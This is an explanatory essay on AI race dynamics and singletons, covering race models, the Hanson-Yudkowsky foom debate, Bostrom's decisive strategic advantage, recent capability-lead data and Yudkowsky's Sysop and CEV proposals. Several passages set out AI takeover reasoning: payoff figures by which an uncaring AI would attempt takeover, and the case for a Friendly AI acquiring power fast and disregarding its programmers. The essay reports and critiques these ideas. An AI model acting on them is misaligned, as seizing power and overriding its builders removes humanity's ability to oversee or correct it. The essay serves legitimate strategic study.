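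Rivals in an AI race would have more to gain than rivals in the nuclear race, partly because being first might matter more. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If AI speeds up research enough, a state only months behind the leader could be many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely. People dispute whether any project could get so far ahead, but a government that thought it possible would have reason to hurry.

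The other reason one project might look safer is the risk of accidents. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, considered whether a test might set fire to the atmosphere. Their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, so history gives little evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk of killing everyone. AI developers might face that choice repeatedly, for example when deciding whether to give AI systems more computing power. The systems could then think faster or run in more copies, but people could no longer supervise them in detail. Competing developers might take such risks because the winner would get most of the benefit of haste, while an accident would threaten all of humanity.

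Shulman and Armstrong expected that the powers most optimistic or most cavalier about the danger would be more likely to take the lead. This is a reason to worry about large numbers of developers even if most of them are careful. Hanson described a similar pattern in space settlement, where settlers who stop to enjoy themselves fall behind the frontier.

Control would be harder because inspectors would have less to look for. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large equipment, but AI research, as Shulman and Armstrong saw it, requires only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to watch both throughout every country that signed. This seems less true today, at least of the most advanced systems. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a leading laboratory's main input as computing power, meaning chips, data centres and electricity.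 A large data centre is hard to hide. Violations would also be harder to punish. Other states can impose sanctions on a country that secretly builds a bomb, but a country that secretly started an intelligence explosion might become strong enough to ignore them.

Shulman and Armstrong suggested that the first power to gain a decisive advantage from early AI might use that advantage to impose safety rules on everyone else, which would give the world a chance to "go slow" on later steps. That power would be a singleton, or close to one. They also named permanent totalitarianism as one possible danger of a national monopoly.

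### "Racing to the Precipice"

In their outline, they promised a mathematical model of the race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) published one in *Racing to the Precipice*. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

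The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If it is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ so much that taking more risks seldom changes the winner, but if it is close to zero, the winner depends almost entirely on how much risk each team takes.

Each team values building a working AI at 1, a rival building one at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity, and a disaster at 0. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

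Suppose there are two teams, with *μ* = *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both chose total safety, each would have a 50 per cent chance of winning, with no risk. But a team that lowered its safety to 0.9 would win 59.5 per cent of the time, and its AI would work in nine tenths of those cases, so the team's chance of a successful win would rise to about 53.6 per cent. The other team has the same incentive, so they end up at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither team can do better by changing only its own.

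The same reasoning gives the equilibrium for any number of teams. Let all of them choose safety *s*, and let one of them lower it by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*. Since all the AIs work with probability *s*, winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The expected gain is therefore *εse/μ*. The cost is the extra chance of disaster, *ε*, but the team bears this only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

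*se/μ* = 1/*n*, so *s = μ/(ne)*.

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the teams take full precautions if *μ* is at least *ne*. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ/(ne)*. With *μ* = *e* = 1, this is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, but still gains as much as before by taking slightly fewer precautions.

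Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
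| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in every column. A team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning unless it takes large risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. At *e* = 1, a team with a lead of 0.2 sets its safety at 0.2, because at any higher level the runner-up would gain by taking more risk and overtaking it. The average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, which gives the 67 and 83 per cent in the last row.

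Extra teams can sometimes reduce the danger. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors. At *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, for instance, the risk is about 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five, though it is already small with two.

### Fewer racers are not one ruler

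The model supports having fewer teams and friendlier ones. When nobody knows any team's capabilities, the two are interchangeable, because the formula depends on the number of teams (*n*) multiplied by their hostility (*e*). Halving the hostility among four teams reduces the danger exactly as much as merging them into two. Armstrong and colleagues recommended both. They suggested that teams could build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or join forces, and could also agree to take more care than they would at equilibrium. They were less definite about secrecy, because it can hinder trust.

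In the model, a single project (*n* = 1) would be safest of all, but only because a team that is not in a hurry can choose total safety. This assumes that careful people know how to make a powerful AI safe. If they don't, a project without rivals could still fail through ignorance, and there might be no other experienced team to notice the mistake.

The model also leaves out tyranny. A dictator whose AI did exactly what he wanted would count as a success. The other teams would receive 1 − *e*, and people who belong to no team are not included at all. Enmity matters only because it makes teams hurry. So the model cannot be used to weigh the danger of a disaster against the danger of giving one group control of the result, the dilemma Shulman and Armstrong had described two years earlier.

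The game also ends when somebody builds the first AI, so a joint project could disband the next day and still provide every benefit of merging that the model describes. Anyone who wants a permanent singleton needs a further argument, for example that new races would follow or that Bostrom's evolutionary pressures would resume.

### What later models changed

In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Emery, Park and Trager questioned the 2013 model's assumptions that the smallest advantage guarantees victory and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When luck played a moderate part in a two-sided race, making capabilities public was often safer than letting each side know only its own. Rivals who learned that they were far apart competed less, and this outweighed the danger from rivals who learned that they were close. Greater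 enmity still made the race more dangerous, and so did allowing the loser's AI to do harm, because weak competitors then cut more corners on safety and each side relied on the other to be careful.

The finding about numbers has held up better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches or exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks. In the model, splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a firm would suffer from a rival's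 catastrophe whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well try to win. But the model supports consolidation only in some circumstances, and a firm that could convincingly commit itself to caution would lead its rivals to slow down too.

Gan models the number of laboratories separately from the rules they follow. Three laboratories race from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each gains commercially from arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Gan set the probability of catastrophe with three laboratories at 75 per cent. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the comparisons mean much. The probability is 53 per cent with two laboratories and 81 per cent with four or five.

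If a common rule sets the pace for all three, the probability falls to 6 per cent, even though they remain separate companies. According to Gan's equation, a sole laboratory would choose the same pace, so merging the three would not lower the probability further. Even without a rule, the probability would be 12 per cent if arriving early no longer improved a laboratory's chance of commercial leadership. In this model, competition for commercial leadership causes much of the danger that seems to come from having several projects.

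To reach the 6 per cent probability, the laboratories would have to devote just 0.06 per cent of their computing power to making AI more capable, and the period would last 69 months instead of 18. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the probability would fall only to 47 per cent. Each laboratory would gain by speeding up, so they would not keep to the slow pace voluntarily, and somebody would have to enforce it. A national government could do so at home, but foreign laboratories would be outside its reach, like the untaxed region in the earlier example of taxing fast-growing economies.

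Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if each published every advance immediately, because none could get ahead. This does not strictly contradict the 2013 result, because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can learn how capable their rivals are, while Gan's laboratories share the capability itself.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does the most to weaken the case for a controller. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and any AI above the threshold puts both firms at risk. The main analysis covers equilibria in which each firm responds to the current state of the race. If the risk is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or hold back. If the risk is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing no longer is. Under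 restraint, the leading firm pauses at a point it chooses until its rival or the safety threshold catches up, without any authority forcing it to.

A much simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same pattern. Two careful players earn 59 points each, while a careful player facing a reckless one earns 5.4. A reckless player earns 121.6 against a careful player and 68 against another reckless one, before accounting for the chance of losing everything. If each player must always be careful or always be reckless, the only equilibrium is for both to be reckless when that chance is below about 51.5 per cent, and for both to be careful when it is above about 92.1 per cent. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria.

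*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the idea that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as it is often described, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. One of its reasons is that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The description is also wrong in the intermediate range of the two games, because a side that expects its rival to be careful does best by being careful too. Each side there needs assurance that the other will be careful, and a ruler over both would provide more than that.

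That assurance depends on firms being able to see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, teams chose their precautions once and could not respond to one another, so knowing about each other's capabilities could only tempt them to take fewer. When firms can watch and react, openness makes restraint easier to sustain, which reverses the 2013 model's practical advice. But Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms know how great the danger is. Two firms that believed it was small would race, and Shulman and Armstrong expected such optimists to be in the lead.

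## Would one project pull far enough ahead to rule?

An AI race matters to the question of a singleton only if one project can gain a permanent lead. If every advance reached rivals within months, the first project to build a very capable AI would make a lot of money, but the world would stay multipolar. A singleton could then form only slowly or by consent, and there would be time to argue about it. But a project that nobody could catch might impose one within a few years. Two people who agreed about the merits of a single world power could therefore still disagree about whether it deserved attention now, because they expected different leads.

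*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) sets out the two main positions in a long series of blog posts, most of them from late 2008. "Foom" was slang for an AI improving itself very fast. Yudkowsky expected this to happen in one place and leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected growth to spread through trade and shared innovation, as it had after earlier inventions.

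### The company that improves its own tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and repeat the process until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding. By his count, such bursts of mutual improvement had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate no more than three times in history.

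The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 that a team should use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood the most powerful invention of the century years before almost anyone else, but it did not take over anything. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have helped, because good tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, would be different.

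Yudkowsky thought one project could pull far ahead because of what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Douglas Engelbart's computer mouse lets an engineer work a little faster but doesn't improve the brain that does the inventing, whereas an AI that rewrites itself improves its own ability to invent. He thought this difference explained why Engelbart had not taken over the planet as human brains had.

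Hanson also listed what widens or narrows the gap between the best competitor and the rest. It widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when early wins bring resources for later ones, and when someone can easily seize and defend a valuable resource. It narrows when firms need one another's products, follow common standards and leak information. The earliest life of our kind seems to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth, but the pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller edge. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. The two men therefore largely agreed on what makes a winner, but disagreed about which conditions an AI project would meet.

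Yudkowsky thought a very short lead might be enough. In one of his examples, a state develops working researchers on a chip one day before anybody else, in a world that already has advanced nanotechnology. Within an hour they have rebuilt themselves to run at 100,000 times human speed, and an hour later at a million times. They can do more than eleven years of thinking in an hour at the first speed, and about 2,700 years in a day at the second. The example depends heavily on the nanotechnology, because researchers who needed an ordinary factory to make their next chips would spend much of their head start waiting.

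### "Total Tech Wars" and "Singletons Rule OK"

On 29 November 2008, in a post called "Total Tech Wars", Hanson discussed the effect of making the forecast. Any new technology creates winners and losers, so people can describe its arrival as a battle. If one side believes that its opponents will accept only total victory, it will suppress dissent at home, put everything into getting ahead and refuse to share or trade. Its opponents then have good reason to do the same. Hanson wrote that a total war "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists".

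Hanson applied this to uploads, the largest disruption he thought more likely than not. If engineers learned to scan and model brains well before computers became cheap, uploads would replace human workers gradually as the cost of computing fell. If the last breakthrough in modelling came when computers already cost far less than wages, the group that made it could suddenly become enormously rich. A group that believed itself at war might use that wealth to gain military superiority. But Hanson thought nothing in the technology made this necessary, because in a society with peace and property, local winners seldom hurt others much by spending their gains. He wanted the new firms to seek profits and come to depend on one another. He added that governments are bad at guessing which technological races they can win and tend to overestimate the benefit of being first. He thought anyone who expected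 AI to differ from every other big technology should explain why.

Yudkowsky found the phrase "total tech war" inflammatory and preferred "winner-take-all". He replied that whether talk of war could bring one about depends on the technological landscape. If the landscape is smooth, no one takes everything even if all the participants keep secrets. If it is steep, secrecy lets one participant pull away through compound growth, while sharing keeps them together. If it has a cliff, sharing doesn't protect them, because they could trade every discovery up to a certain date and the next one would still let its maker take over the world. He therefore held that talk of war could create a war only in a steep landscape. He thought nanotechnology had a steep landscape and AI had one with a cliff.

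This answers Hanson only if people can tell whether they are on steep ground or near a cliff. A government that wrongly believes it is near a cliff will hoard its discoveries and arm itself just as it would if it were right, and on steep ground this could produce the winner it feared. So Hanson's plea for careful language still applies until somebody has good evidence for the cliff. He told Yudkowsky that he had not yet seen the argument for it.

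Yudkowsky published his full reply, "Singletons Rule OK", the next day. He defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to leave some local party with the *option* of becoming a singleton. He was describing the technology, without endorsing that outcome. Hanson had written that it makes little difference to the losers whether the winner shoots them or lets them starve. Yudkowsky answered that a mind could hold supreme power without shooting people, letting them starve, or even telling them how to live.

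He was equally sure that an AI with no concern for humans would take the option. In the comments on Hanson's post he had used invented figures to compare the choices, valuing sharing and trading at 10 for such an AI and taking over the universe at 1,000. These figures assume that a takeover cannot fail. If it could fail and leave the AI with nothing, an AI that cared only about its average result should still attempt it whenever the chance of success was above 1 per cent. An AI that disliked risk, or that would gain little from having the whole universe rather than half, would need better odds.

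Yudkowsky also wrote that a future without a singleton seemed "obviously abhorrent". Some of his reasons were familiar, such as endless spending on defence and the race for the cosmic commons that Hanson had described. A newer one was that somebody with a private star system and enough computers could torture vast numbers of captive minds, and only a rule that held everywhere could prevent this. Even if no mind could improve itself fast enough to take over, he would still want uploads to set up a common constitution, built into the computers they ran on and controlled by majority vote.

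Yudkowsky's wish for a singleton did not depend on his forecast that one would arrive suddenly. Still, he and Hanson each predicted roughly what suited their own feelings about central power, and Yudkowsky noticed that those feelings were almost opposite. James Miller, who wrote a guest post for the debate, suggested that the forecasts might not conflict, because Hanson was describing the period just after the first uploads and Yudkowsky the eve of an intelligence explosion, which might be many years apart.

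### From a head start to a decisive advantage

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it dominate the world. He argued that the answer depends mainly on how the time between one project and the next compares with the length of the takeoff.

To estimate the gap between projects, he looked at six Cold War military and space technologies, including atomic bombs, satellites and long-range missiles. The second superpower followed the first after about 1 to 4 months in three cases and 36 to 60 months in the other three. He called a takeoff fast if it lasted hours, days or weeks, and slow if it lasted many years or decades. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

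An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a superintelligence is a thousand times as capable as a human-level AI, capability grows at a steady percentage rate during the takeoff, and one project starts six months before its only rival.

| Length of takeoff | Where the rival is when the leader finishes | Leader's capability compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | Has not started | 1,000 times |
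| One year | Halfway through | 32 times |
| Six years | Eleven twelfths of the way through | 1.8 times |

In the six-week case, the leader has the world's only superintelligence for about twenty weeks before its rival begins. In the six-year case, the rival is nearly as strong, and an alliance of several such rivals could be stronger than the leader.

Takeoffs may not be steady, though. Bostrom treated the speed of improvement as the effort and skill applied to improving a system, divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which he called recalcitrance. At first the effort comes mostly from people. At what he called the crossover, the system begins to contribute more than everybody else combined, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. He imagined a one-year takeoff that takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. A project with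 a six-month lead would then finish three months before its rival reached the crossover. Although the two takeoffs would overlap, the leader could have time to disable its rival and form a singleton.

Bostrom counted copying, along with taxes and anti-monopoly laws, among the forces that hold a front-runner back. But he compared the follower to a racing cyclist, who loses the shelter of the riders ahead by dropping too far behind. A project that far behind might be unable to use discoveries made on a more advanced system. An AI might also keep secrets better than a company of humans, because it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire.

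The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the strongest objection at the time in a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) guide to the chapter for an online reading group. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group does further research more slowly than the rest of the world and earns most by selling or leasing what it has. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everybody else. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

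Commenters replied that a project need not outproduce the world to dominate it. One pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew empires of millions with a few hundred men each. Others answered that disease and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for forecasts of AI, thought this made the comparison better, since an AI could also take sides in human quarrels and end up dominant. Christiano thought a very successful firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal its way to dominance. Shulman had similarly doubted in 2008 that any American or Chinese president who understood what was happening would leave such a firm in private hands. Confiscation would protect the world from the firm, but it would give the government the lead.

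In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) questioned whether a decisive strategic advantage requires a sudden jump. He was answering people who expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth across many projects and coalitions to balance whoever was in front. He later defined a soft takeoff as an Industrial Revolution 10 to 100 times faster than the original. At that pace, a six-month lead would be worth between 5 and 50 years of the original, and in the nineteenth century 50 years was a long time for an army to be out of date. The comparison assumes that rivals cannot speed up their copying and spying to match. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and he offered an improved version.

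### Having the power and using it

Bostrom thought that the United States might have been able to turn its early nuclear monopoly into a singleton. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both favoured launching or threatening a first strike to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1946 the US government instead proposed the Baruch plan, under which an international agency would control uranium mining and nuclear technology, and the great powers would give up their United Nations vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the Soviet Union and its allies would be outvoted. The United States did not launch a first strike, and it lost its monopoly.

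Bostrom listed several reasons why people might let such an opportunity pass. Most people benefit less and less from additional resources, so they would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. They may refuse on principle to do certain things, whatever the benefit. They know that revolutions seldom turn out as planned. They also have reason to fear their own allies. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can later push out the remaining twenty-five, and then twenty of the thirty-five can do the same to the other fifteen. Each of the original hundred may therefore prefer to keep the old rules.

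A superintelligent AI might have none of these restraints. It could value resources without limit, have no scruples, see the consequences more clearly and have no fellow conspirators to fear. Only the last of these follows from its being a single agent, and the others depend on how people build it. A small group of people in command of a superintelligence would still have ordinary human doubts but much less need for accomplices.

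The Americans also held back because conquest by nuclear war would have been monstrous. Bostrom thought many more leaders would be tempted if they could disarm every other country at the press of a button without hurting anyone. He also suggested that if a country used overwhelmingly effective propaganda to bring about a fair and representative world government, intending to benefit everybody, it was not clear that there would be even a cogent moral objection. This is surprising, because it would be odd to say that people had chosen a government they accepted because of a campaign designed to be irresistible, even if they had not exactly been conquered.

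### What a wise singleton would need

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to excel at tasks such as hacking, persuasion, strategy and technological research. He called such an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeded the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so at most one agent could have a given superpower at a time. The reading group's guide to the next chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. He argued that the small increase in brain size that produced humans brought a large gain in power, but the much larger increase before it did not. He asked whether a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Davis is right that brain size proves little. But a system that could out-invent and outwit everyone else together would be powerful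 almost by definition, so his objection bears mainly on whether greater intelligence would bring that ability.

Bostrom distinguished power over rivals, which is relative, from the level of ability a civilisation needs to reach the stars. He called that level the *wise-singleton sustainability threshold*. A set of capabilities exceeds it if a patient system that understood existential risks and faced no intelligent opposition could use those capabilities to settle and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe. He estimated that probes travelling at half the speed of light could eventually reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars.

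He thought the threshold was surprisingly low. In his view, present-day humanity is well above it and lacks only unity and wisdom. Perhaps humans were already above it 20,000 years ago, when they had fire and stone axes. A united and patient humanity would not have to hurry, since natural disasters are unlikely to destroy it over the relevant period. It could improve its education and decision-making, and leave machine intelligence and synthetic biology until later.

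Once a system has passed the threshold, extra ability makes little difference to how far it can eventually go, but a strong opponent may make a large one. Takeoff speed therefore matters because a fast takeoff may leave no opponents. The threshold also gives no reason to trust whoever wins, because its definition assumes that the singleton is wise as well as unopposed. An unwise singleton with the same abilities might destroy itself, or reach those stars and do something dreadful with them.

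### Leads in 2025 and 2026

Present competition looks much more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single index of AI capability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, no later model has led the index for even a third as long as OpenAI's GPT-4. After Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024, the top model changed 17 times up to June 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks. Companies may stay ahead for longer, because a company that replaces its own leading model keeps the lead.

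The gaps between groups of developers are longer. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, ranging from 4 to 14. Edwards and Emberson (May 2026) put the lag of open models, which anyone can download and run, at four months. These gaps are near the short end of Bostrom's Cold War list, as one would expect if information leaks and followers learn from leaders.

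Progress has also become faster. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In an April 2026 Epoch AI report, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A follower that stays seven months behind can therefore still fall further behind in capability, because a seven-month lag amounted to a little under 5 points at the old pace and amounts to nearly 9 at the new one.

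One doubling of pace is far short of an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) judged that the feedback loops, in which AI helps produce better AI, were not yet self-sustaining but were getting stronger. In Bostrom's terms, this would suggest that the crossover is still ahead. How today's gaps would change after the crossover depends on the shape of the curve, and we can work out one case from an illustration Bostrom gives.

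In the illustration, human effort contributes a constant amount, *c*, and recalcitrance falls in proportion as capability, *I*, rises. Before the crossover, capability grows at the rate *cI* and doubles every 18 months. The crossover comes when *I* equals *c*. The system's own effort then counts as well, so the rate becomes (*c + I*)*I*. If *t* is the number of months since the crossover, the solution is

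*I = cx*/(1 − *x*), where *x* = 2^(*t*/18 − 1).

The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Capability reaches a thousand times its crossover level just before the eighteenth month, when the formula goes to infinity. If two projects follow this curve independently, one later than the other, the leader's edge changes as follows.

| Leader's head start | Edge when the leader reaches the crossover | Edge when the leader is 1,000 times past it |
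|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 6% | 65 times |
| Four months | 17% | About 170 times |
| Seven months | 31% | About 310 times |

An edge of 6 per cent would hardly show in a ranking, and the leading project might well lose it at the next release. But if capability grows at an accelerating rate, the same head start can become a 65-fold advantage in just under 18 months. If capability instead kept doubling every 18 months, the edge would still be 6 per cent. A close race today is consistent with both futures, so we cannot tell from it which one to expect.

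The figures in the last column are much less reliable than the contrast between the columns. No real quantity grows to infinity, and Bostrom offered the curve only as an illustration. Improvements might become harder to find as the easy ones ran out. The calculation also assumes that the follower doesn't buy, copy or steal anything from the leader, and in a race this important somebody would surely try all three. A rival state that saw the leader's progress accelerating might attack its data centres.

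Hardware is another reason for doubt. Bostrom thought that the first human-level AI might need little computing power, in which case its owners could quickly run it on thousands of times as much. He allowed that it might instead come from a large project whose expensive machines nobody could cheaply multiply. The second possibility looks closer to what happened. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that five of the largest data-centre companies own more than two thirds of the world's AI computing power. A developer already using a large share of the world's best chips cannot quickly get a thousand times more, although better software might have some of the same effect.

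But the same concentration weakens Christiano's argument. He calculated that a team with a billion dollars would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity, so a project with a hundred billion would need only a hundredfold gain. The leading organisations are no longer small, and some would start a takeoff with far more resources than people had in mind in 2014.

A lead might also become permanent without any explosion. RAND, an American research organisation, describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which a country with better AI uses it more widely, reinvests the proceeds and so improves its AI faster than its competitors can. The post *Decisive Economic Advantage* traces the idea to Bostrom's concept and proposes testing whether the leader's advantage shrinks or grows over time, instead of the usual test of who is ahead. Counting how often the lead changes hands cannot settle this. An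 average lag cannot settle it either, because a slowly closing gap and a slowly widening one may both average seven months.

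## Whose values was the single power meant to serve?

A project that nobody could catch up with could decide how everyone lived, so it would matter a great deal whose wishes it carried out. People willing to see a machine hold that power generally assumed that it would act for humanity as a whole and that its builders would have no more say over it than anyone else. If so, it would hardly matter who finished first, because the winner would be handing control to everyone.

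### An operating system for the solar system

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) explained how he thought programmers could build a "Friendly" AI, one whose actions people would recognise as benevolent. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the work. Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to grow far more intelligent than any human and then have to decide how much power to take. He guessed that it would become a "Sysop" (computer slang for a system operator), a single AI acting as the underlying operating system of the solar system and, later, of all human space.

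Yudkowsky reached this idea through Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are uploads living in "polises", each perhaps a few metres across. Everyone there is free, immortal, rich and peaceful, and he asked why the peace would last. If weapons beat defences, one aggressor is enough to end it. He compared each new superintelligence to a card being turned over, with the aggressor as the ace of spades that eventually comes up. If defences beat weapons, the peaceful polises are safe, but so is one whose rulers torture captive minds. He raised this second danger again in his 2008 debate with Hanson. A Sysop would prevent both the aggression and the torture.

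Without a single power, the second problem is harder to solve than the first. Existing superintelligences might solve the first by agreeing to inspect every new one. But if defences were perfect, the other polises could not free the prisoners of one that refused to sign, by any agreement among themselves.

Under the Sysop, people could do as they liked with their own property until they tried to harm someone. A man who started turning his property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get something like a computer's error message. Beyond these few protections, Yudkowsky imagined the Sysop offering each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the solar system if they uploaded themselves, or a home on Earth if they didn't. Anyone who created a new citizen might have to give that citizen enough computing power to live on, so that people could not make themselves poor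 by copying themselves, a danger Bostrom foresaw for uploads. In daily life the Sysop might be as hard to notice as the enforcer Bostrom described in 2005. But it would begin by dividing up the solar system, and control over territory is one of the powers that make something a singleton.

Yudkowsky trusted a machine with this much power because he thought that people fear power from long experience of other humans, who evolved to abuse it, and that a designed mind need not share this tendency. He therefore saw no good reason for a Friendly AI not to acquire power as fast as it could, though he said this held only if power corrupts humans alone. He answered the case for checks and balances similarly. A group of people is often more trustworthy than one person because people rationalise their own selfish mistakes but notice other people's. He thought an AI that did not rationalise would gain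 nothing from having colleagues.

This covers only mistakes caused by selfishness. An unselfish AI could still be wrong about what people want, and a second AI, built by another team with other methods, might notice the error. Auditors and scientific referees similarly catch many errors made by honest people.

Yudkowsky insisted that the programmers would not be in charge. He answered the question of who he was to decide what counts as friendly with "Absolutely nobody!" Once finished, the AI would turn down any request from its programmers that it would turn down from a stranger. The programmers would not even decide whether there should be a Sysop. If the AI found it unsafe for all of humanity to depend on a single system, for instance, it would leave many independent civilisations in place. He treated other objections as factual questions of the same kind, including the claim that it is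 morally unacceptable to impose any single underlying rule on everyone. But an AI cannot settle that claim just by predicting what will happen, because it also needs moral views, which it has to get from somebody.

### What people would want if they knew better

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed drawing the AI's values from all of humanity. The AI would act on the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they hope to be and had grown up further together, but only where those wishes agree. LessWrong's wiki entry of the same name summarizes the aim as an AI that does what we want it to do rather than what we tell it to do.

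In the simplest example, Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He guesses and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would have asked for that one if he had known where the diamond was.

The AI would start from a model of each person's mind, as detailed as the task required. It would correct false beliefs and work out what people would conclude if they were smarter or had longer to think. It would also take account of who they wish to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people, when his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his own. An AI that knew this would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because Fred would be horrified by it if he hated less. The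 AI would then estimate how people would change by living and arguing with one another, since nobody grows up in isolation.

All this takes the AI further from the actual Fred. Yudkowsky called the distance short if Fred would agree with the conclusion as soon as somebody explained it, medium if he would need a long education first, and long if no explanation could make him understand it.

The AI would then compare everybody's extrapolated wishes. It would judge agreement by how many people shared a wish and how strong and settled the wish was, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In one example, people's remote future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that nobody alive can follow. That would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes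 they have. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

Yudkowsky described the extrapolation as a way to work out what arrangement people would choose, which might be another AI, a constitution, a legislature or no AI at all. He hoped for a small set of background rules that anyone could learn, which would give humanity time to grow up. As people became wiser, their actual votes would gradually replace the AI's estimates.

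### The fever and the hill

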